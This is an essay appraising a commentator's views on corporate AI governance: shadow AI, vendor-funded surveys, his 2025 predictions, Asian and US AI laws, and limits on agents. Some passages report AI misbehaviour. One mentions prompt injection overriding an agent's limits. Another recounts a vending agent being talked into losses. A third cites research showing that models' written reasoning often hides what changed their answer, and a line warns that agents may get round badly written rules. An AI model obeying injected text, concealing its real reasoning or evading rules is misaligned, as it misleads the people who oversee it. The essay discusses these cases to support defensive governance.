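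Patel opposes banning AI, but he wants staff to keep company data out of tools the company has no contract for. These positions are consistent as long as the company offers an alternative. Greenlight is therefore the most important of the 3 Gs, because without it, "avoid public tools" effectively bans AI for most employees.

Banning AI tools can drive some use underground and still reduce total use. DNV's *The Shadow AI Catch-22* makes a common argument against bans, claiming that they have not stopped adoption and have only pushed it out of sight, creating shadow AI, the use of tools that the organisation has not approved. DNV sells cyber security services, so it benefits when companies worry about shadow AI. If 600 employees would use public tools openly without a ban and 200 would use them secretly with one, the ban would cut use by two thirds. Whether the company is safer would depend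 on what those 200 people do and how much it matters that nobody can see them.

The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, is more careful. It considers a blanket ban unlikely to work "in isolation" and suggests that employers find out which tools staff need and how to provide them lawfully. It also accepts that the risks will outweigh the benefits for some organisations. Its position therefore allows a ban combined with training and enforcement.

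Some governments have started by prohibiting generative AI. Sanchez-Graells, in *GenAI in the public sector*, discusses Irish guidance recommending that departments not permit it until they had assessed the risks, adopted usage policies and made staff aware of safe use. Dutch guidance from December 2024 also ruled out generative AI in principle and singled out tools for which the government had no contract, such as ChatGPT. Both are closer to Patel's position than an outright ban would be, because the Irish guidance set conditions for lifting the restriction and the Dutch guidance raised much the same concern about uncontracted tools as he does. A department that holds confidential data and has no approved tool yet has good reason to prohibit generative AI for a few months, but it risks never carrying out the assessments.

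It is less clear how much shadow AI disappears once a company supplies approved tools. By Patel's account, approved tools lag behind the consumer versions and employees want the latest features, so some may keep using unapproved ones. Participants in Loeb & Loeb's discussion reported that staff underuse licensed tools when they lack the knowledge or confidence to use them. An employee who finds the approved note-taker confusing may go back to the free one. A company could test the effect by giving approved tools to some departments a few months before others and comparing how much traffic each sends to unapproved tools. None of these sources reports such a test, so the case for greenlight rests mostly on common sense. The case is still strong, because an approved tool protects the data of everyone who switches, even if many people don't.

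### Who paid for the evidence

Much of the research on AI governance comes from companies that sell it. Zapier, which sells software that connects and automates workplace tools, found in *The Ultimate Enterprise AI Governance Report* that 56% of leaders struggle to apply AI governance consistently across teams, tools and workflows. The finding is believable and matches what participants told the law firm, but it measures how many leaders agreed with a statement and is little evidence of how much data their companies lost.

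The claim that governance makes money has the same problem. In his keynote, Patel cited three surveys for it:

- PwC (2025) found that 58% of executives say responsible AI increases the return on AI investments.
- McKinsey (2025) listed efficiency and lower costs, consumer trust and a better brand reputation as the top benefits of investing in AI governance.
- DataCamp (2026) found that organisations with mature AI literacy programmes were twice as likely to report a positive return on AI.

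PwC and McKinsey sell AI consulting, DataCamp sells training courses, and each published research that makes its own services look worthwhile. IBM similarly sells AI governance software, and the footnotes to its *The phantom ROI in AI* cite its own research on how governance "increases velocity" and a 2025 study of data breaches that it produced with the Ponemon Institute. The plainest example is *AI will create enormous value. Governance will decide who captures it*, by Heyman, who runs the governance software company OneTrust. Fortune labels the article as paid content.

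Patel named his sources on the slide, and a commercially funded survey can still be right. What the surveys measure is a bigger weakness than who funded them. Executives who have spent money on responsible AI have a reason to say it paid off. DataCamp compared organisations that differ in many ways besides training. A profitable, well-run company can afford both a good training programme and good AI projects, so the two would appear together even if the training added nothing.

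A compliance officer who needs a budget would have a stronger case with figures from their own company, such as how many weeks a typical project waits for review and how many of those a simpler process would save.

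## Ten predictions for 2025 and what happened

In the last days of 2024, Patel published ten predictions for 2025 in issue 3 of his newsletter. Some are precise enough to score as right or wrong, but most are not.

| Prediction | Precise enough to score? |
|---|---|
| 1. AI agents will challenge existing governance frameworks | No, almost any difficulty would count |
| 2. Limits designed specifically for agents will emerge | Partly |
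| 3. More countries will pass AI laws, but there will be no "Brussels effect" | Yes |
| 4. The US will pass no sweeping federal AI law | Yes |
| 5. Boards will demand a return on AI investments | No |
| 6. AI literacy will become a core part of AI strategy | No, though the EU's literacy duty did start in February 2025 |
| 7. Companies will need policies for AI that employees train themselves | No, he allowed that it might not happen in 2025 |
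| 8. Models will handle much longer inputs, which will increase privacy risks | Yes, for the length |
| 9. Hallucination (made-up output) will improve but remain unsolved | Partly |
| 10. Explainability will become a competitive advantage | No |

Patel hoped readers would judge the list by how well it helped them set priorities, not by how many predictions came true. That is a fair aim for a newsletter, but it makes the list hard to fault, because someone who spent 2025 preparing for AI agents cannot easily tell whether another priority would have been better. He also gave no probabilities, so a safe prediction looks as impressive as a bold one.

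### AI laws outside the EU

The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named it in a 2012 article. Companies may follow EU rules everywhere because running one version of a product is cheaper than running several, and other governments may copy the rules. Patel was writing about governments. He expected no country to regulate as strictly as the EU, because worries about competitiveness would outweigh the trade benefits of matching EU standards. His heading, "no Brussels effect", is broader than that argument, because a country can borrow much from the EU and still adopt less strict rules.

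South Korea did that, though Patel had left it off his list of countries with AI laws in progress. It approved its law in December 2024, the month he was writing (MLex, *South Korea's landmark AI law to go into full force as planned*, 2026), and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes it as following the EU's risk-based approach. Companies offering "high-impact" AI need risk management plans, human oversight and documentation, much as providers of high-risk systems do in the EU.

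The penalties are much lighter than the EU's, though. Park (2026) gives a maximum fine of 30 million won, about $20,000, whereas fines under the EU AI Act can reach €15 million or more. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for US exporters, the Korean government is deferring most fines for at least a year. Extra safety duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

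Japan's law contains no fines. Under the *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (Japanese Law Translation, 2025), the main duties of businesses are to "endeavor" to make active use of AI and to cooperate with government measures. The government can investigate harmful uses, but it responds with guidance and advice. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* explains that Japan deliberately avoided strict rules to encourage investment after a period of low AI adoption.

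Taiwan passed its law on 23 December 2025, shortly before Patel's deadline. It has only 20 clauses, according to Stanford FSI's *Taiwan's AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia*. The law sets seven principles for the government's own AI policy and promises subsidies for the industry. Taiwan has since published a framework for classifying AI risks, but the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as a tool for the authorities that will write the actual rules.

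Italy's 2025 law doesn't test the prediction, because Italy is in the EU and already had to apply the Act, but it does show how a national law can add to a company's work. *Italy passes its own law on artificial intelligence* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the law creates no new obligations relative to the Act. Yet it describes a duty to inform workers about AI that is broader than the Act's, which covers only high-risk systems. An employer in Italy that prepared only for the Act could miss this duty.

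Patel was right about these countries at the end of 2025, and still right a year later. China is a harder case for his claim that no country would go as far as the EU. His keynote lists four sets of Chinese rules, on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and labelling. Each is narrower than the Act, but not necessarily less strict. A company's EU compliance work will cover part of what Korea requires, but the company still needs someone to check local details, such as notices in Korean.

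### The United States

Patel predicted that the US would pass no sweeping federal law to promote responsible AI, and none passed in 2025. This was the safest prediction on the list, since Donald Trump had just won the presidency and his party had won both houses of Congress. Patel also expected more state laws, and in September 2025 California adopted a safety law for developers of the most advanced models. He saw a risk of cuts to federal initiatives that stemmed from President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked on his first day in office.

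Patel did not foresee the federal attempts to block the state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on them from a budget bill. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force that would challenge them in court. A company operating across the US therefore ended 2025 with more state rules to follow and less certainty about which would remain in force. The AI Omnibus created a similar problem for companies in the EU.

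### Setting limits for a travel-booking agent

The most useful part of issue 3 is Patel's example of a travel company whose AI agent books and changes trips for customers. He suggested the company might require the customer's approval before each booking and make the agent offer several options. It could also rule out bookings above a certain cost or with inflexible cancellation terms. It would not want the agent to share one customer's itinerary with another.

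Suppose a customer asks for a flight to Lisbon on Thursday for at most €400. A chatbot would suggest flights, while an AI agent would search, pick one, pay and email the itinerary, so a mistake can cost money before anyone notices.

The company could write Patel's limits into the agent's instructions, but prompt injection from a web page could override them. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, favour restricting an agent's privileges outside the language model. In this case, the payment system would reject any booking the customer hadn't confirmed. The agent's database login would give access only to the records of the customer it was serving, so it couldn't share another customer's itinerary.

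The company needs a cap on the total cost of each trip as well as on each booking. If the only cap is €400 per booking and a website error makes the agent buy a €390 ticket three times, the agent spends €1,170 without breaking the rule.

Approval has a different weakness: people who have to approve everything stop reading what they approve. Woodward, Patel and Maran, in *Human Out of the Loop*, slides for a 2026 IAPP conference, argue that putting a person in front of every action is slow and expensive, and that staff bypass the check under pressure. They recommend five levels of oversight, depending on what the action could do. For the travel company, those levels might look like this:

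| What the agent wants to do | Oversight |
|---|---|
| Search for flights | None at the time, but the system logs it |
| Reserve a room with free cancellation | Staff receive an alert |
| Pay for a flight | The customer approves |
| Book a €20,000 group trip | Two managers approve |
| Open another customer's itinerary | The system blocks it |

If the agent takes 2,000 actions a day and each review takes a minute, reviewing them all would take more than 33 hours. Reviewing only the 5% that commit money would take an hour and 40 minutes. The time saved depends on sorting the actions correctly. Woodward and colleagues suggest sorting them by business area, process, type of decision and details such as the amount of money involved and whether the company can reverse the action. Each company still has to set its own thresholds.

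### From the example to a set of safeguards

Patel kept developing this idea. In the abstract for an October 2025 talk, published by AI, Data & Analytics Network, he argued that traditional governance frameworks were not built for agents and promised to explain which decisions companies should not hand over to them. His April 2026 keynote lists five groups of safeguards. Three were already in the travel example, namely human approval, limits on what an agent may do, and limits on its tools and data. The two new ones are logging and the ability to stop an agent and undo its work, though issue 3 has a precedent for the second, since a ticket with flexible cancellation terms is a purchase the company can undo.

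Woodward and colleagues also distinguish four ways agents enter a company. Employees build them with simple tools, technical teams develop them, the company buys them from vendors, or someone turns them on in software the company already has. Agents in existing software bypass purchasing checks, as the recruiter's chatbot did, and a single provider may offer hundreds of them.

Patel compiled more than 80 resources in *The Ultimate Agentic AI Governance Resource Guide*, which Reletter shows he updated in spring 2026. Busy compliance officers can follow his first tip from issue 3, which was not to try to read everything.

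### What companies do with their agents

Patel's keynote cites *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that companies already closely limit what agents can do on their own. His slide describes a study of 306 technical and business leaders, but the 306 were practitioners building agents. The main analysis covers only 86 systems in production or pilot use, along with interviews with 20 teams.

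The results suggest that Patel's prediction of special limits for agents had come true in the companies studied by the end of 2025. Among the deployed agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 teams had set the sequence of tasks in advance. Some agents could read data but not change it, and one team gave its agent the same access rights as the person using it.

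Pan and colleagues recruited many participants through their own networks and events, and they warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates. They collected the data between April and November 2025. Agents can now work on much longer tasks, so the ten-step figure is probably out of date.

The findings also fit poorly with another of Patel's slides, which describes taking the human out of the loop as the core purpose of agentic AI. The teams in the study deliberately kept people in the loop, and Pan and colleagues think this could last as a design principle. Companies do face the economic pressure Patel describes, but they can also have an agent prepare work for an expert to approve, as many of these teams did.

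### The vending machine

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes Anthropic's trials of its model Claude running office vending machines. In the first trial, the agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. Anthropic then improved the model and the oversight tools and added a second agent as "CEO", and results in its own offices got much better. But at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters in December 2025, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

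Customer approval, the first limit in the travel example, would not have helped the shop, because its customers were the ones taking advantage of the agent. The shop needed limits that protected its owner, such as a payment system that refuses any sale below cost and a rule that staff approve unusual orders. A travel company needs both kinds of limit, because its customers may want protection from an expensive mistake and some of them will try to talk the agent into a free upgrade.

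The second agent's supervision could not prevent the losses at the newspaper, so a company should also be cautious about relying on one AI system to supervise another instead of setting a hard limit.

### Do agents break the existing frameworks?

The AI Act doesn't define "agent", but its definition of an AI system covers agents, and the duties it imposes depend on what the agent does. Under Nannini and colleagues' classification, a customer service agent that handles refunds mainly has to meet transparency and data protection rules, while an agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk.

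The difficulty comes when an agent changes after its provider has checked it. Under the Act, a change that the original assessment did not foresee and may affect compliance can count as a "substantial modification". A recruitment agent might store past decisions, gain access to new tools and gradually rank candidates differently, without anyone changing its code. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. Patel's conference slides repeat this conclusion, but they are not independent support for it because one of his co-presenters, Elena Maran, co-wrote the paper.

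Researchers disagree about whether the problem lies in the Act itself. Nannini and colleagues think the Act already addresses the risks in principle, but that companies lack finished standards and official guidance. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act's design is a poor fit for agents, because lawmakers wrote it for systems with stable risks and a clear division of responsibility between companies. Guidance could solve the first problem, but the EU might have to amend the Act to solve the second.

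Without waiting for an answer, a vendor can switch off a recruitment agent's long-term memory, limit it to a fixed list of tools, log its actions and repeat the bias tests after every update. The agent will be less capable, but the vendor will be able to show what changed and when.

Patel expected the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 to come under the same strain. That seems less likely, because both describe a process that a company can repeat whenever an agent changes. The more likely problem is that they are too general. Singapore has tried to provide more specific guidance. It released a draft framework for agents on 22 January 2026, three weeks after Patel's deadline, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Governance Frameworks Offer a Roadmap for Managing Risks* (2026). The updated version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), followed in May. Patel and his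 co-presenters summarise Singapore's approach as limiting an agent's access to what its task needs and requiring human approval for sensitive actions, much as he had proposed for the travel company.

### Hallucination and reliability

Patel predicted that generative AI would become more accurate, but that by the end of 2025 companies would still not use it where an error could be a critical safety risk. His reason was that a model can give different answers to the same question. But a model can also give the same wrong answer every time, so this is only part of the problem. His 2026 keynote is clearer because it treats inconsistency and inaccuracy separately.

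"Improved but not solved" can also hide a trade-off. Suppose an old model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and says it doesn't know the other 20. A new model answers 80 correctly, gets 15 wrong and says it doesn't know the other five. The new model makes half as many errors, but when it lacks the right answer, it gives a wrong one 75% of the time, up from 60%. People who have learned to trust it may also check its answers less. A company should ask a vendor both how often the model is wrong overall and how often it gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

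The evidence from deployed agents mostly supports Patel for 2025. Pan and colleagues found that reliability was the main obstacle for developers, and that 74% relied on people to check their agents' output. Some uses were still serious, such as one team's agent that reviewed medical necessity when preparing requests for insurance approval. Companies did use generative AI where errors could hurt someone, but they had an expert check the output before it could affect a patient. Models still made things up in late 2026, so the broader prediction held for a second year.

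### Explanations and reasoning

Patel predicted that models that write out their reasoning step by step would become easier to explain, and that explainability would become a selling point in fields such as healthcare and finance. It is hard to establish whether explainability won any sales. The larger problem with the prediction is that a model's written reasoning can leave out what produced its answer.

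Researchers at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by slipping hints into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. A CV ranker could likewise attribute a candidate's high score to her experience when the name of her university had raised it. A buyer would learn more by changing only the university on test CVs and checking whether the scores change.

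In the same prediction, Patel said that highly advanced, human-like reasoning was "a long way off" and perhaps impossible with existing designs. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Patel's April 2026 keynote still listed a lack of grounded reasoning among generative AI's core limitations, but by late 2026 AI was solving research problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Compliance teams should not count on AI reasoning poorly. An agent that reasons well can still make a bad purchase, and it may also be better at finding a way around a badly written rule.

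### Returns, home-made AI and longer inputs

Patel expected boards to ask harder questions about returns, and companies to measure them in more standard ways. Boards plausibly did ask, but measurement lagged behind. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 80% of practitioners with deployed agents cited higher productivity as a reason for building them, yet only 39% of teams compared their agents with existing software or human work, which a board needs in order to tell how much the agent added.

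His prediction that employees would train their own AI was half right. In 2026, Woodward and colleagues wrote that all employees can build agents with simple tools. But employees mostly do this by writing instructions and connecting data, not by training models. Even among the professional teams Pan and colleagues interviewed, 14 of 20 used models without further training. Company policy should therefore focus on what employees' agents can access and do.

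The prediction about longer inputs was correct but not very bold, since Google already offered a model with a limit of two million tokens (short pieces of text) in 2024. Patel cited a limit of 128,000 for OpenAI's newest models, and in his 2026 keynote he gave a limit of more than a million, enough for several books. His accompanying privacy warning was more useful, because an employee who once pasted a single contract into a chatbot can now upload a whole folder of them.
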